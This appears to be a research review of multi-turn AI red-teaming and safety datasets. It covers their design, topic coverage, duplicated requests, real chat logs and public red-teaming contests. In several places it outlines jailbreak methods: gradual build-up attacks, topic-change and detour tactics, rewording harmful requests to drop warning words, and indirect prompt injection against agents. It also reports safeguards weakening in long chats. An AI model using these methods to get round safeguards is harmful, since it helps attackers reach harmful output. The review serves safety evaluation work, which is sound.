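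Assigning subjects produced much more even coverage than letting workers choose them. The smallest of the six categories, which covers self-harm and the abuse of vulnerable people, has 594 dialogues, or 15% of the total. In Anthropic's dataset, where workers chose, the cluster for suicide and self-harm held 0.8%. The categories aren't equivalent, but the gap is large enough that assigning subjects must account for much of it.

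### The seven sets compared

| Set | Size | Exchanges | Who wrote the user's side | Harm categories | Harmful request | Does the subject change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1,400 dialogues | 3 | GPT-4, with some human edits | 14 | Last | No |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 537 conversations | 5.4 on average, up to 34 | Experienced red-teamers | 6, plus biosecurity, with removals | Varies | Perhaps, in brief detours |
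| RedQueen | 56,000 or 5,539 dialogues | 3–5 | 40 templates | 1,400 listed intents | Depends on the template | No, one intent per dialogue |
| *SafeDialBench* | 4,053 dialogues | 3–10 | Annotators | 6, in 22 scenarios | After a build-up | Gradually, in one of seven strategies |
| MultiBreak | 10,389 conversations | 2–6 | Mostly trained language models | 26 | After a build-up | Some drift, but one intent |
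| *SafeMT* | 8,000 dialogues | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Three language models | 17 | Usually last | From a harmless opening, in one of four methods |
| STEER (test set) | 3,227 dialogues | 1–10, average 6.3 | Two language models | Those of its source sets | Usually late | One dialogue type rules it out |

The lengths in the table assume that Yu and colleagues count exchanges, with the tested model completing the third, and the lengths for RedQueen are second-hand. Such counts are easy to get wrong. For example, dialogues in *MTMCS-Bench* have three turns, but STEER gives their average length as four turns in one table and three in another.

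Comparisons of harm categories are no more reliable. A table in *SafeDialBench* marks CoSafe as covering only one of its six categories, aggression. But the categories CoSafe took from BeaverTails include discrimination and sexually explicit content, so the entry is at best a very narrow reading of CoSafe's coverage.

### Almost nothing comes after the harmful request

According to Yu and colleagues, older dialogue datasets, including Anthropic's, usually put the attack near the beginning, where a model can spot it more easily. Most newer sets put it later, which makes them better for testing whether a harmless lead-up can disguise a request.

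It also means that most of these conversations end with the attack, so they are no better than Anthropic's for testing whether refusing or complying affects how a model handles the next topic. Such a test would need at least one more exchange after the harmful request, and preferably several.

The harm-first dialogues in *MTMCS-Bench* are a partial exception, but their follow-up questions pursue the same harmful aim, so continued caution is justified. If the follow-up were unrelated, caution could be a mistake, and a test would need to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful replies.

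### How the designs keep conversations on one subject

The attack in CoSafe depends on staying with one subject, because the last question refers to earlier turns and doesn't make sense without them. RedQueen fills each template with a single intent. STEER explicitly forbids unrelated content in one of its three dialogue types, where the generator must break a risky request into harmless-looking messages that all relate to the original intent.

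The rules for *SafeDialBench* are almost as strict. Annotators choose the theme before they begin, write opening questions that focus the model on the core topic, and move from broad questions to specific ones. Colleagues then read every dialogue and return any they find illogical or irrelevant, so a dialogue that left its topic for three exchanges might be sent back. Experts check between 20% and 50% of each day's work and return the whole day's batch if fewer than 95% of the items pass.

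One of the seven strategies, "topic change", starts on a harmless subject. It passes review because each step follows from the one before, as in the drift from sport to violence described earlier. It was one of the two least effective strategies on the four models for which the paper compares them in detail. This is only weak evidence that changing the subject is harmless, because the strategy only approaches a single goal gradually. A sudden switch might be more or less effective.

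The similarity filter in MultiBreak has a comparable effect, though its purpose is to catch conversations that have wandered away from the intent they were supposed to pursue. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The filter compares the vector for the intent, q, with the vector for the full series of user messages, q_adv:

$$\text{faith}(q, q_{adv}) = \cos\big(\text{Enc}(q), \text{Enc}(q_{adv})\big)$$

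The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A conversation whose cosine is below a set threshold is left out of the dataset, no matter how well the attack works.

If a conversation gives equal space to two unrelated intents, and its vector is simply the sum of theirs, its cosine with either intent is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With three intents the cosine is 0.58, and with k intents it is 1/√k. Real embeddings don't add up so neatly, but each new subject still moves the conversation away from the one intent that the filter checks. A short harmless opening would usually lower the cosine less, so the filter allows some drift.

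*SafeMT* includes a "topic change" method taken from *SafeDialBench*. The user first chats about the picture or another harmless subject, then makes the harmful request. Each dialogue has only one picture, and the harmful request also concerns it, so the two parts usually have at least the picture in common. The paper compares role play, image references and images of random noise as attack methods, but not topic change, so it gives no separate success rate for topic-change dialogues.

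*SafeMT* inserts random harmful questions into some dialogues, along with prewritten answers that follow a fixed, cooperative pattern to set a bad example. Because the tested model doesn't answer these questions itself, they don't give it a second request on which it can fail.

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks is less tidy, which is useful here. Every HarmBench attack had one target behaviour, but Li and colleagues did not tell attackers how to reach it. One attacker suspected that a model could still recall deleted attempts, and so asked about harmless things such as sheep in New Zealand between attempts, without knowing whether this helped. This is the clearest case in these sets of someone deliberately changing the subject completely. None of the dataset's seven tactic labels covers such detours, so anyone looking for them would have to read the conversations.

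### Looking for datasets with several subjects

One literature search for datasets from 2025 and 2026 found none that clearly puts several unrelated subjects, or several harmful intents for the model to answer, into each conversation. It could easily have missed one, particularly if the dataset's makers describe it in other terms. *Many-turn Jailbreaking* (2025), by Yang, Xiao and colleagues, which *SafeDialBench* cites among earlier multi-turn benchmarks, may be such a dataset.

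Two papers use the term "context switch" for conversations that stay in one subject area. *MTMCS-Bench* applies it to its harm-first design, in which only the tone changes and the goal stays the same. *Useless but Safe?* instructs a simulated user to respond to a refusal by "context switching", which means moving to a related subtopic that serves the same innocent purpose, for instance from persuasion techniques to rhetoric. This is a good test of whether a model recovers from an unnecessary refusal.

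In *DailySafe* (2026), the user has one harmless everyday task throughout the conversation, and the danger comes from facts that emerge along the way. In its matched tests, one earlier fact changes while the final request and all the images stay the same. If the model's answer doesn't change when it should, the model has failed to use the history.

The same kind of matching would suit a test of topic change, and with prewritten conversations nobody would have to write a new attack. A researcher could put one CoSafe dialogue before another from a different harm category and compare the model's final reply with its reply to the second dialogue by itself. There are 1,400 × 1,300, or about 1.8 million, such ordered pairs. The joins would be abrupt, and the test would need a harmless first dialogue of the same length as a control, because the added length alone might explain any difference.

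### When the user can't respond to the model

The user's messages in a prewritten test stay the same whatever the model replies. In one example from *SaFeR-Steer*, an ordinary model and a retrained version of it receive the same four messages. The ordinary model supplies what the second message asks for, and the retrained one declines. The fourth message still asks the model to put everything together, even though the retrained version has refused to supply the pieces.

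Test sets with fixed messages probably underestimate how often a determined person would succeed, especially against models that refuse early. STEER makes the same criticism of fixed templates as training data. Its training method uses a model that rewrites each attack in response to the last reply, but its main test set still consists of fixed dialogues.

A test set can also keep the conversation coherent by fixing the assistant's side. *SafeDialBench* gives each tested model the recorded history, including replies that GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM wrote, and asks it to continue. The next user message then always makes sense, but the history may contain things that the tested model would never have said. For example, a model that would have ended the attack at the second exchange may be tested at the fifth, with a history in which it appears to have cooperated.

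*SafeMT* strengthens this effect by removing refusals that might have reminded the tested model of its safety rules. The resulting score is a useful measure of whether the model will worsen a conversation that has already gone badly, but it doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get that far.

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks lacks the original model replies, so users can only send its messages to a new model and let it write its own replies, which risks the messages no longer making sense. Many of the messages were also specific to one defence. Attackers said that one of the four models would produce gibberish after certain words, so they invented substitutes. Against a model without that weakness, the substitutes serve no purpose and may make the user look more suspicious.

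The dataset also contains only attacks that succeeded against four versions of Llama 3. If a new model resists 90% of them, new attackers could still succeed much more than 10% of the time, because they can look for that model's particular weaknesses. They could also succeed less often, because the dataset leaves out attacks that failed.

### What fixed messages are good for

Giving every model the same test keeps the attackers' luck and skill out of the comparison. Other researchers can also repeat the test, or run it again on the same model after a change to its training.

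Using the same conversations makes comparisons more precise too. Suppose two models each fail on a share p of n conversations, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is positive when the same conversations tend to defeat both. The standard error of the difference between their failure rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.3, n = 1,000 and separate conversations for each model (ρ = 0), the standard error of the difference between the two models' rates is 2.0 percentage points. If both models are tested on the same conversations and ρ is 0.6, it falls to 1.3 points. Reaching the same precision with separate conversations would take 2,500 conversations per model.

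Scores from different test sets are hard to compare because their makers define a successful attack differently. In *SafeDialBench*, a judge scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the attack succeeds if the lowest score is below 7. Yu and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the proportional fall in a harmlessness score between the original single question and the three-exchange version. By that measure, the rate for Llama 3 was 30.5%, while a classifier found harmful replies in only 11% of its conversations.

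## Audits of topic coverage and duplicated requests

A large test set may contain few different tests. If users in all 1,000 conversations asked the library model who the murderer is in *The Lamp at Harrow Point*, a perfect score would show only that the model can withhold that one answer. Some researchers have looked for gaps and repetition by cataloguing what published datasets cover, and others by counting how many of a dataset's requests differ in substance.

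### What 144 datasets cover

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. They put a list of 44 datasets on a website in January 2024 and asked other researchers for suggestions, which added 51. They then found another 49 by following the references in the papers behind those 95. They chose this method over a keyword search, which would have returned thousands of results and still missed datasets that never mention "safety". The review includes only text datasets that anyone could download, which rules out image-based sets such as *SafeMT*.

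This method depends on who saw the website and which papers cite each other. The full list in the appendix includes CoSafe, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and Anthropic's 2022 attacks, but not Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks or RedQueen, although both came out before the cutoff. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some relevant datasets.

Of the 144 datasets, 53 cover safety broadly, 33 cover social bias, 25 cover one narrow aspect of safety and 23 cover moral or social values. The other ten serve purposes such as training chat filters. More than half of the datasets from 2018 to 2021 (14 of 25) were about bias, and 13 of those tested for gender bias.

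The review does not give the number of datasets made up of conversations. It classes 88 datasets as "chat", but that category includes single questions and instructions, and the codebook has no field for the number of turns. The codebook does have a free-text field for what counts as one entry, such as a conversation, so someone could probably estimate the number from the public spreadsheet.

The clearest gap is in languages, since 113 of the datasets are only in English and another ten are only in Chinese. Röttger and colleagues also found very few datasets of natural conversations between people and models. They point out that tests built around determined attackers miss the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm.

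The review checked nine popular benchmarks and found that none was comprehensive. The broadest, TrustLLM, covers malicious instructions, bias and values, but not sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or knowledge of chemical weapons. The review did not count datasets by type of harm, so it can't show which harms are rare across the whole collection.

Reuse is also increasing. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign that the field is maturing. Because datasets can share entries, a model that passes ten of them may have passed far fewer than ten independent tests.

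### Newer catalogues

In a later review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that 143 of them (68%) test models only through isolated questions and answers. Some of the other 67 may only supply context or allow several trials, so the share that uses real multi-turn dialogue is probably below a third.

The same review found that 170 benchmarks test only for known risks that their makers defined in advance, and that just 72 state which risks they leave out. One author classified the benchmarks and a second checked the results. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise.

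Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 benchmarks, 165 of them only in English, and argues that the best-known ones cluster around familiar risks. Solanke's counts differ from those of Röttger and colleagues on whether the field is still growing. Solanke found that new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023 and fell by 18% the next year, while Röttger and colleagues counted a rise from 43 to 59. The two catalogues use different inclusion criteria, so percentages from either one describe that catalogue better than they describe the field.

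Totals for a whole dataset can also hide gaps in particular languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 21 resources separately. It found no data on self-harm or sexual content that people had originally written in Hausa or Swahili. The multi-turn conversations in those two languages came from one project, which generated them with a language model and translated them by machine.

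The same text also appeared in several datasets. One Swahili collection of 101,014 labelled items merges three others that were already in the audit. Counting it as new material would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data.

### When two requests count as one

Exact copies are easy to find. To find requests that say the same thing in different words, researchers usually use an embedding model to turn each request into a vector, then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors (134,940 pairs for a set of 520 requests). Any pair with a similarity above a chosen threshold counts as a duplicate, and the researchers keep one request from each group of duplicates.

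The threshold matters a lot. Take three requests to the library model:

- **A:** "Who is the murderer in *The Lamp at Harrow Point*?"
- **B:** "Which character turns out to have done it in *The Lamp at Harrow Point*?"
- **C:** "Who is the murderer in *The Bell at Mercy Cove*?"

A and B have the same intent, and C has a different one. But A and C share most of their wording, so an embedding model might well give them a higher similarity score than A and B. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.78 for A and B, 0.86 for A and C, and 0.60 for B and C.

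At a threshold of 0.9, all three requests count as distinct. At 0.8, A and C merge and B stays separate, which gives the right number of intents but the wrong groups. At 0.7, A matches both B and C, so grouping all linked requests yields only one intent. No threshold groups A with B and leaves C by itself, which is the correct result.

Readers also need to know the embedding model to interpret a threshold, since 0.7 may be strict for one model and loose for another.

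### Distinct intents in the multi-turn sets

Song and colleagues used this method to compare MultiBreak with four earlier multi-turn sets. The table gives their counts and the shares calculated from them.

| Set | Entries | Distinct intents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 537 conversations | 406 | 76% |
| CoSafe | 1,400 conversations | 961 | 69% |
| *SafeDialBench*, English part | 2,037 conversations | 1,078 | 53% |
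| RedQueen | 1,400 listed intents | 656 | 47% |
| MultiBreak | 10,389 conversations | 2,665 | 26% |

RedQueen has 56,000 templated dialogues, about 85 for each distinct intent. MultiBreak has the lowest share in the table because it deliberately includes several attacks per intent.

Repeating an intent can be useful, because two conversations that pursue the same goal in different ways can show whether the approach matters. Some of the repetition in *SafeDialBench* may come from using several attack strategies for similar goals. Repetition becomes a problem when people use the number of conversations to measure how many harms a dataset covers.

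The researchers who produced these counts were comparing rival datasets with their own, and they chose the method and the threshold. They give the threshold as 0.7 but name one embedding model in the main text and a different one in the appendix, which makes the figures hard to reproduce. All four older sets probably contain a lot of repetition, but the exact percentages could change considerably with another model or threshold.

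The appendix also lists how many of MultiBreak's intents came from each collection of single prompts. These counts add up to exactly 2,665, the total number of intents, so all of them seem to come from single-prompt collections, even though MultiBreak also drew on conversations from older multi-turn sets. Two of the collections supplied 62% of the intents. A gap in those collections would therefore carry over into MultiBreak, however varied its conversations are.

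### Repetition and warning words in AdvBench and HarmBench

Many other datasets borrow from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench, whose standard part has 200. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited both for repeated requests and for words that make the harmful purpose obvious.

More than 45% of the requests in AdvBench had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. For comparison, Golchin and Wetter ran the same check on equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's requests had a close match, compared with just over 6% of the maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication: 16% of its requests had a close match, compared with 3.5% in its maths sample.

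The comparison with maths problems probably exaggerates the difference. Two maths problems can require the same calculation but look unrelated because one is about apples and the other about trains. Requests in AdvBench often start with the same few words, which makes them look more alike. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce the effect of these shared openings. Even so, a request whose similarity to another is 0.99 adds almost nothing to a test.

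The audits of AdvBench also show how much the results depend on the method. After removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter had 207 requests left from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench. Song and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 and had 125 and 155 left. The lower threshold explains part of the gap. Song and colleagues also seem to have removed duplicates across all their sources at once, because their "unique" counts for the individual sources add up to 3,010, the size of the combined pool. A request that appeared in both AdvBench and another collection would then have counted towards only one of them.

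Duplicates make a score less precise than it looks. Suppose a model fails on 10% of AdvBench and always treats near-duplicates alike. With 520 independent requests, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, but with 207 it is 2.1 points, and higher if some requests have many more copies than others. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates also make models look safer than they are, but this is true only if models tend to refuse the repeated requests. Repeating requests that models usually answer would make the models look less safe.

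Golchin and Wetter listed the most common words and phrases in the two datasets to look for warning words. Many were openly criminal, such as "steal", or became incriminating in context, such as "without getting caught". People with bad intentions have good reason to avoid such language, so a test full of it may measure whether a model reacts to certain words more than whether it recognises a harmful purpose.

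Their results support this. When they removed the obvious warning words from the requests but kept their purpose, every model they tested gave harmful replies far more often. They conclude that scores on the original requests overestimate safety. They used the same language model to reword the requests and judge the replies, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Multi-turn sets that borrow intents from these lists usually reword the requests, so they may avoid the warning words, but the intents are still repeated.

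### The same label can mean different harms

Onuoha and colleagues found at least ten incompatible ways of classifying harm in the resources they audited. To compare these classifications, they read each label's original definition and matched the label to one of six common categories only if the definition fitted. They did not assume that a dataset covered a harm based on a label's name alone.

Their own categories differ from MultiBreak's in ways that would change the counts:

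| Example | Onuoha and colleagues | MultiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting someone without mentioning a group | Harassment, separate from hate speech | In the same category as hate speech |
| Encouraging an eating disorder | Probably self-harm, which includes "disordered behaviour" | Not mentioned under self-harm, which covers self-injury and suicide |
| Planning to attack one person for private reasons | In none of the six categories | Violence and physical harm |

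A dataset of only personal insults would therefore contain a lot of hate speech under one scheme and none under the other. The last row of the table comes from a real audit by Onuoha and colleagues, who had to leave a small set of Hausa requests about violence against individuals out of their coverage figures because their extremism category requires an ideological or communal motive.

Requests with the same label can also differ in what the user wants the model to do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues cite an analysis in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into separate groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. A model could do well on a dataset of mostly planning requests and badly on one of mostly role-play, even if both datasets define violence identically.

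### Long lists and uneven coverage

The number of categories also says nothing about how many conversations each one contains. To compare coverage across datasets, Song and colleagues used a language model to combine the labels from public datasets into 26 categories, then relabelled MultiBreak and its four rivals. They measured evenness with a score based on entropy:

$$D = -\frac{1}{\log 26}\sum_{i=1}^{26} p_i \log p_i$$

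Here p_i is the share of conversations in category i. D is 1 if all 26 categories have equal shares and 0 if every conversation is in the same category.

High scores can be misleading. A dataset with half its conversations in one category and the rest spread evenly over the other 25 would score 0.71. One that had nothing in 13 categories and covered the other 13 evenly would score 0.79, higher than SafeDialBench and RedQueen.

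D is easier to interpret as the number of equally common categories that would give the same score, which is 26 to the power of D.

| Set | D | Equivalent number of equal categories |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 0.942 | 21.5 |
| CoSafe | 0.843 | 15.6 |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 0.810 | 14.0 |
| *SafeDialBench* | 0.762 | 12.0 |
| RedQueen | 0.680 | 9.2 |

The list of categories affects the ranking. It has separate entries for unsafe medical guidance, unlicensed legal advice, risky financial advice and dangerous technical advice. Song and colleagues say the older sets often lack guidance-related topics like these. A list that combined all four into one category would penalise the older sets less.

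MultiBreak's topic coverage is also uneven. Song and colleagues group its categories into nine broader ones. High-risk advice makes up 24.8% of the conversations, sexual content makes up 2.3%, and self-harm and manipulation by AI systems together make up 2.7%. Between the original pool of intents and the finished set, high-risk advice rose from 8.2% to 24.8%, while fraud and market deception fell from 20.2% to 8.7%. The construction process kept attacks that worked, so the final mix of topics partly reflects which attacks succeeded against the models used to build the dataset. An average score over the whole set gives high-risk advice about nine times as much weight as self-harm and manipulation by AI systems combined.

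The score also uses only one category per conversation, so it does not reflect topic changes within a conversation. If 1,000 conversations all moved from fraud to self-harm, and the labelling model classified each by its opening topic, D would be 0, the same as for 1,000 conversations about fraud alone.

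## Real conversations and public red-teaming contests

People who use chatbots for ordinary purposes have no instructions about topic or length. If they rarely change subject within a chat, testing models on one topic at a time may miss very little. Public logs of real conversations are good evidence of how long chats are, but much weaker evidence of how often users change subject, because the researchers who published the logs did not count subject changes.

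### Most chats are very short

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They count each exchange, a user's request and the chatbot's reply, as one turn. The average conversation had 2.5 exchanges, but 59% had only one, and 3.7% had more than ten.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the researchers' own website, where visitors could try 25 models and compare them side by side. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that people chose to share by public link.

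| Log | Period | Conversations | Average exchanges | Median exchanges | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 – May 2024 | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | 1 | 53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April – August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1 | 78% |
| ShareChat | April 2023 – October 2025 | 142,808 | 4.6 | 2 | 62% |

By this measure, Anthropic's four-exchange attacks were longer than a typical chat. The same goes for nearly all the prewritten test sets.

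Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations have at least 11 exchanges, but that is about 38,000 conversations, almost as many as there are attacks in Anthropic's whole dataset. Together they contain at least 16% of all exchanges in the log. In ShareChat, the longest conversations run to hundreds of exchanges.

Average conversation length also varies by product and dataset release. Shared ChatGPT conversations average 5.3 exchanges, while those from Perplexity, which people use more like a search engine, average 1.4. Yan and colleagues list a later release of WildChat with 3.2 million conversations and an average of only 1.6 exchanges. The full collection has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, according to *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web.

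### What OpenAI has said about long chats

Long chats matter partly because a model's safeguards may weaken as the chat goes on. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote on its website that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. It gave the example of a chat in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

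In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its updated GPT-5 model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations that the company had selected for their difficulty.

OpenAI's August statement is unusually direct for a company describing its own product, and OpenAI can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher. But OpenAI did not say how long a chat has to be before the safeguards weaken, or whether changing the subject matters. A chat can be long because the user discusses one problem for 200 messages or because they raise 20 different problems. Experiments with simulated users can separate these two cases more easily.

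### Who is missing from the logs

The people in these logs are not representative of chatbot users. WildChat's users had to find a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site best known among AI developers. About 30% of their IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, so many of them probably had no easy alternative. People with an OpenAI account had less reason to use a service that published their conversations.

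LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias because many of the website's visitors came to test models. Almost half of the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk.

ShareChat includes only conversations that people chose to share and whose links the Internet Archive saved. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations and Claude for less than 1%.

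All three logs probably miss a lot of private conversations, such as those of a person who returns to the same chat every evening to talk about a divorce. A gradual weakening of safeguards could do the most harm in such chats.

Some researchers remove the harmful material from datasets of real conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after excluding those tagged as adversarial or explicit and those that the chatbot refused straight away. This suits a study of everyday failures, but it also removes any conversation that was tagged because the user moved from an ordinary request to a harmful one.

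### Real harmful requests are mostly sexual and often come first

Most people use chatbots for harmless things, but the most common uses differ between datasets. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 62% opened with a request for help with writing and 7% with a request about coding. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding and software were the most common subject. In ShareChat, about 40% of requests were for information.

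The harmful share is small, but estimates of it vary. When Zhao and colleagues ran two automated filters over WildChat, at least one filter flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. Most of the messages they checked that only one filter had flagged were in fact toxic, so the higher figure may be more accurate. One of the filters, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 6.1% in WildChat and 2.9% in ShareChat.

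Filters can also miss many harmful queries. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real queries to an open-source chatbot for *ToxicChat* and found that classifiers trained on existing toxicity datasets did poorly on them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used social media posts, where people insult each other, whereas chatbot users can ask politely for something harmful.

Flagged content in real conversations is sexual far more often than the attacks in red-teaming datasets are. Sexual content made up 89% of the toxic user messages in WildChat and appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In Anthropic's dataset, the cluster for sexual content held 7.4% of the attacks, and in MultiBreak the figure was 2.3%. Part of the gap comes from the moderation tool, whose categories are sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. A calm question about smuggling drugs or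 defrauding an insurer fits none of them, so the logs probably contain more such questions than the flagged data show.

A test should not weight each harm by how often it appears in the logs. Only 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were flagged for self-harm, but one bad reply in such a conversation can matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

The harmful share also varies by model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 23% of conversations with the 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna contained a flagged user message, compared with 3% for a version of Llama 2 that refused far more. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied harassment in the English part of the same log and found that it also varied by model. The rate of hostile first messages differed between models much more than the rate of hostile later messages.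 Since a first message comes before any reply, they conclude that the differences mostly reflect which users each model attracts. They warn against treating any of these rates as typical of chatbots.

In their data, the moderation tool flagged 4.0% of first messages and 3.3% of later ones. Given the number of messages of each kind, about 57% of flagged messages opened a conversation. Most of the newer test sets instead place the harmful request at the end.

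The test sets may still be realistic, because gradual attacks could be more common than the logs suggest. The moderation tool labels messages one at a time, so it would miss a request like "Which of them did it?", which is harmful only because of what came before. But a lot of real misuse is blunt and immediate, and much of it is copied. Zeng and colleagues found that 37% of the messages that either of their two detectors flagged exactly repeated an earlier one. In WildChat, users pasted one well-known jailbreak prompt 3,903 times from only 211 IP addresses.

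Hardly any red-teaming datasets cover conversations in which a user opens with a harmful request and then changes the subject. Logs of real conversations must contain thousands of these, and they could show whether chatbots become too cautious, or not cautious enough, about the next subject.

### How often do users change the subject?

At least 59% of WildChat's conversations have only one exchange, so at most 41% change subject from one exchange to the next.

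ShareChat offers a rough clue about the rest. Yan and colleagues used a language model to list the user's separate goals in each conversation. The median was two for ChatGPT and Claude, and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. But two goals can easily belong to one subject. A user of the library model who asks for a plot summary of *The Lamp at Harrow Point* and then a list of its characters has two goals but hasn't changed the subject.

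The same researchers also sorted every user message into one of 24 categories. They report only the overall shares, but someone could use the labels to count changes of subject from one message to the next. The count would need care, because the classifier was right 82% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would label both messages in a pair correctly only 67% of the time, so up to a third of pairs on the same subject could wrongly look like changes. If real changes are rare, the false ones could outnumber them. The categories are also partly kinds of request, such as seeking information, so a question about the weather at the seaside followed by one about a murderer in a novel might not register as a change.

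### What people do when they talk to each other

Conversations between people provide more direct measurements. For *KdConv* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), pairs of Chinese crowdworkers held 4,500 text conversations about films, music or travel. They marked the facts they used, so the researchers could track topics. Most conversations covered at least two topics only once they passed 15 turns. A turn is one message, so 15 turns is about eight exchanges.

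On average, the conversations had 19.0 messages and 2.3 topics. That is about eight messages, or four exchanges, per topic, which is also the length Anthropic requested for an entire attack. At that pace, a four-exchange test would end around when two people would change topics.

People can change topic sooner if the task requires it. In DuConv, an earlier dataset that Zhou and colleagues use for comparison, participants followed a planned path from one topic to another and covered both in an average of 9.1 messages. So a short test can include a change of topic, but someone has to plan it, and neither topic gets much time.

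KdConv's figures shouldn't be applied directly to chatbots, because its topics are narrow and its instructions encouraged workers to move between them. In one example, the speakers discuss a song, then its singer, then another of his songs. KdConv counts these as three topics, but a red-teaming dataset would treat them as one subject. The narrow topics and the instructions both raise the count, so broader changes of subject must have been rarer than the figures suggest.

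Other differences suggest the opposite. KdConv's messages average 13.5 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a whole conversation averages 257. In WildChat, a single exchange averages 737. Token counts in Chinese and English aren't strictly comparable, but a chatbot user can finish with a subject in one exchange, while two people chatting about a film may need ten messages. A chatbot user can also jump from a tax question to a birthday poem without bothering anyone. But many users probably open a new chat when they change subject, and a dataset that logs each chat separately wouldn't record that as a change.

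The length of a conversation can also depend on the instructions. For *NaturalConv*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) had pairs of people chat about anything they liked, as long as they mentioned a given news article and moved smoothly between subjects. One pair went from the racing driver Michael Schumacher to a Chinese television show about fathers. The rules required at least ten messages from each person, and the average conversation had 20.1 messages, so nearly everyone must have stopped as soon as they could. When Anthropic asked crowdworkers for four exchanges, they also mostly stopped by then.

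### Contests pay people to attack models

Public contests are the other main source of conversations from outside the laboratory. They attract people who want to make models fail, and organizers can assign topics that ordinary users rarely raise.

The best-known early contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, one of its organisers, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. The organisers set 21 topics, ranging from security flaws to misinformation and human rights. Like Anthropic's sets of five dialogues, this format spread topics across conversations and gave participants no particular reason to combine several in one conversation.

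Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, has since run much larger contests. Its first, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, by the company's count, and $40,000 in prizes. Its chief executive told Kahn (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026) that participants defeated some models within minutes and that clever ones could usually defeat even the strongest within about a day. The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

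Gray Swan (2025) listed 44 harmful behaviours for a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, and released them in four waves. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The targets were AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, rather than the plain chatbots of earlier contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes how participants tried to make these agents break their assigned policies.

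The latest large contest goes further in that direction. In October 2026, Gray Swan offered $300,000, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post for an agent to read. These instructions may be unrelated to the user's task, so the agent can face an abrupt change of subject. But the change comes from a document rather than the user, and to resist it the agent must recognise whose instructions to follow. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a chat model handles a user who changes the subject.

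### How prizes affect what people try

Crowdworkers who choose their own subjects tend to avoid upsetting ones and return to those they find easy. A contest with an assigned list corrects this, because someone will attempt each item if there is money attached. But if the rules list 44 behaviours, contestants have little reason to try any others.

Sponsors' priorities also affect which attacks people attempt. The $300,000 for hidden instructions is large compared with the total for 19 contests since 2024, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts at just over $1 million. The spending is sensible given how many companies now deploy agents, but it draws skilled people away from testing ordinary conversation. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the newer attacks take more technical expertise and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attempt them.

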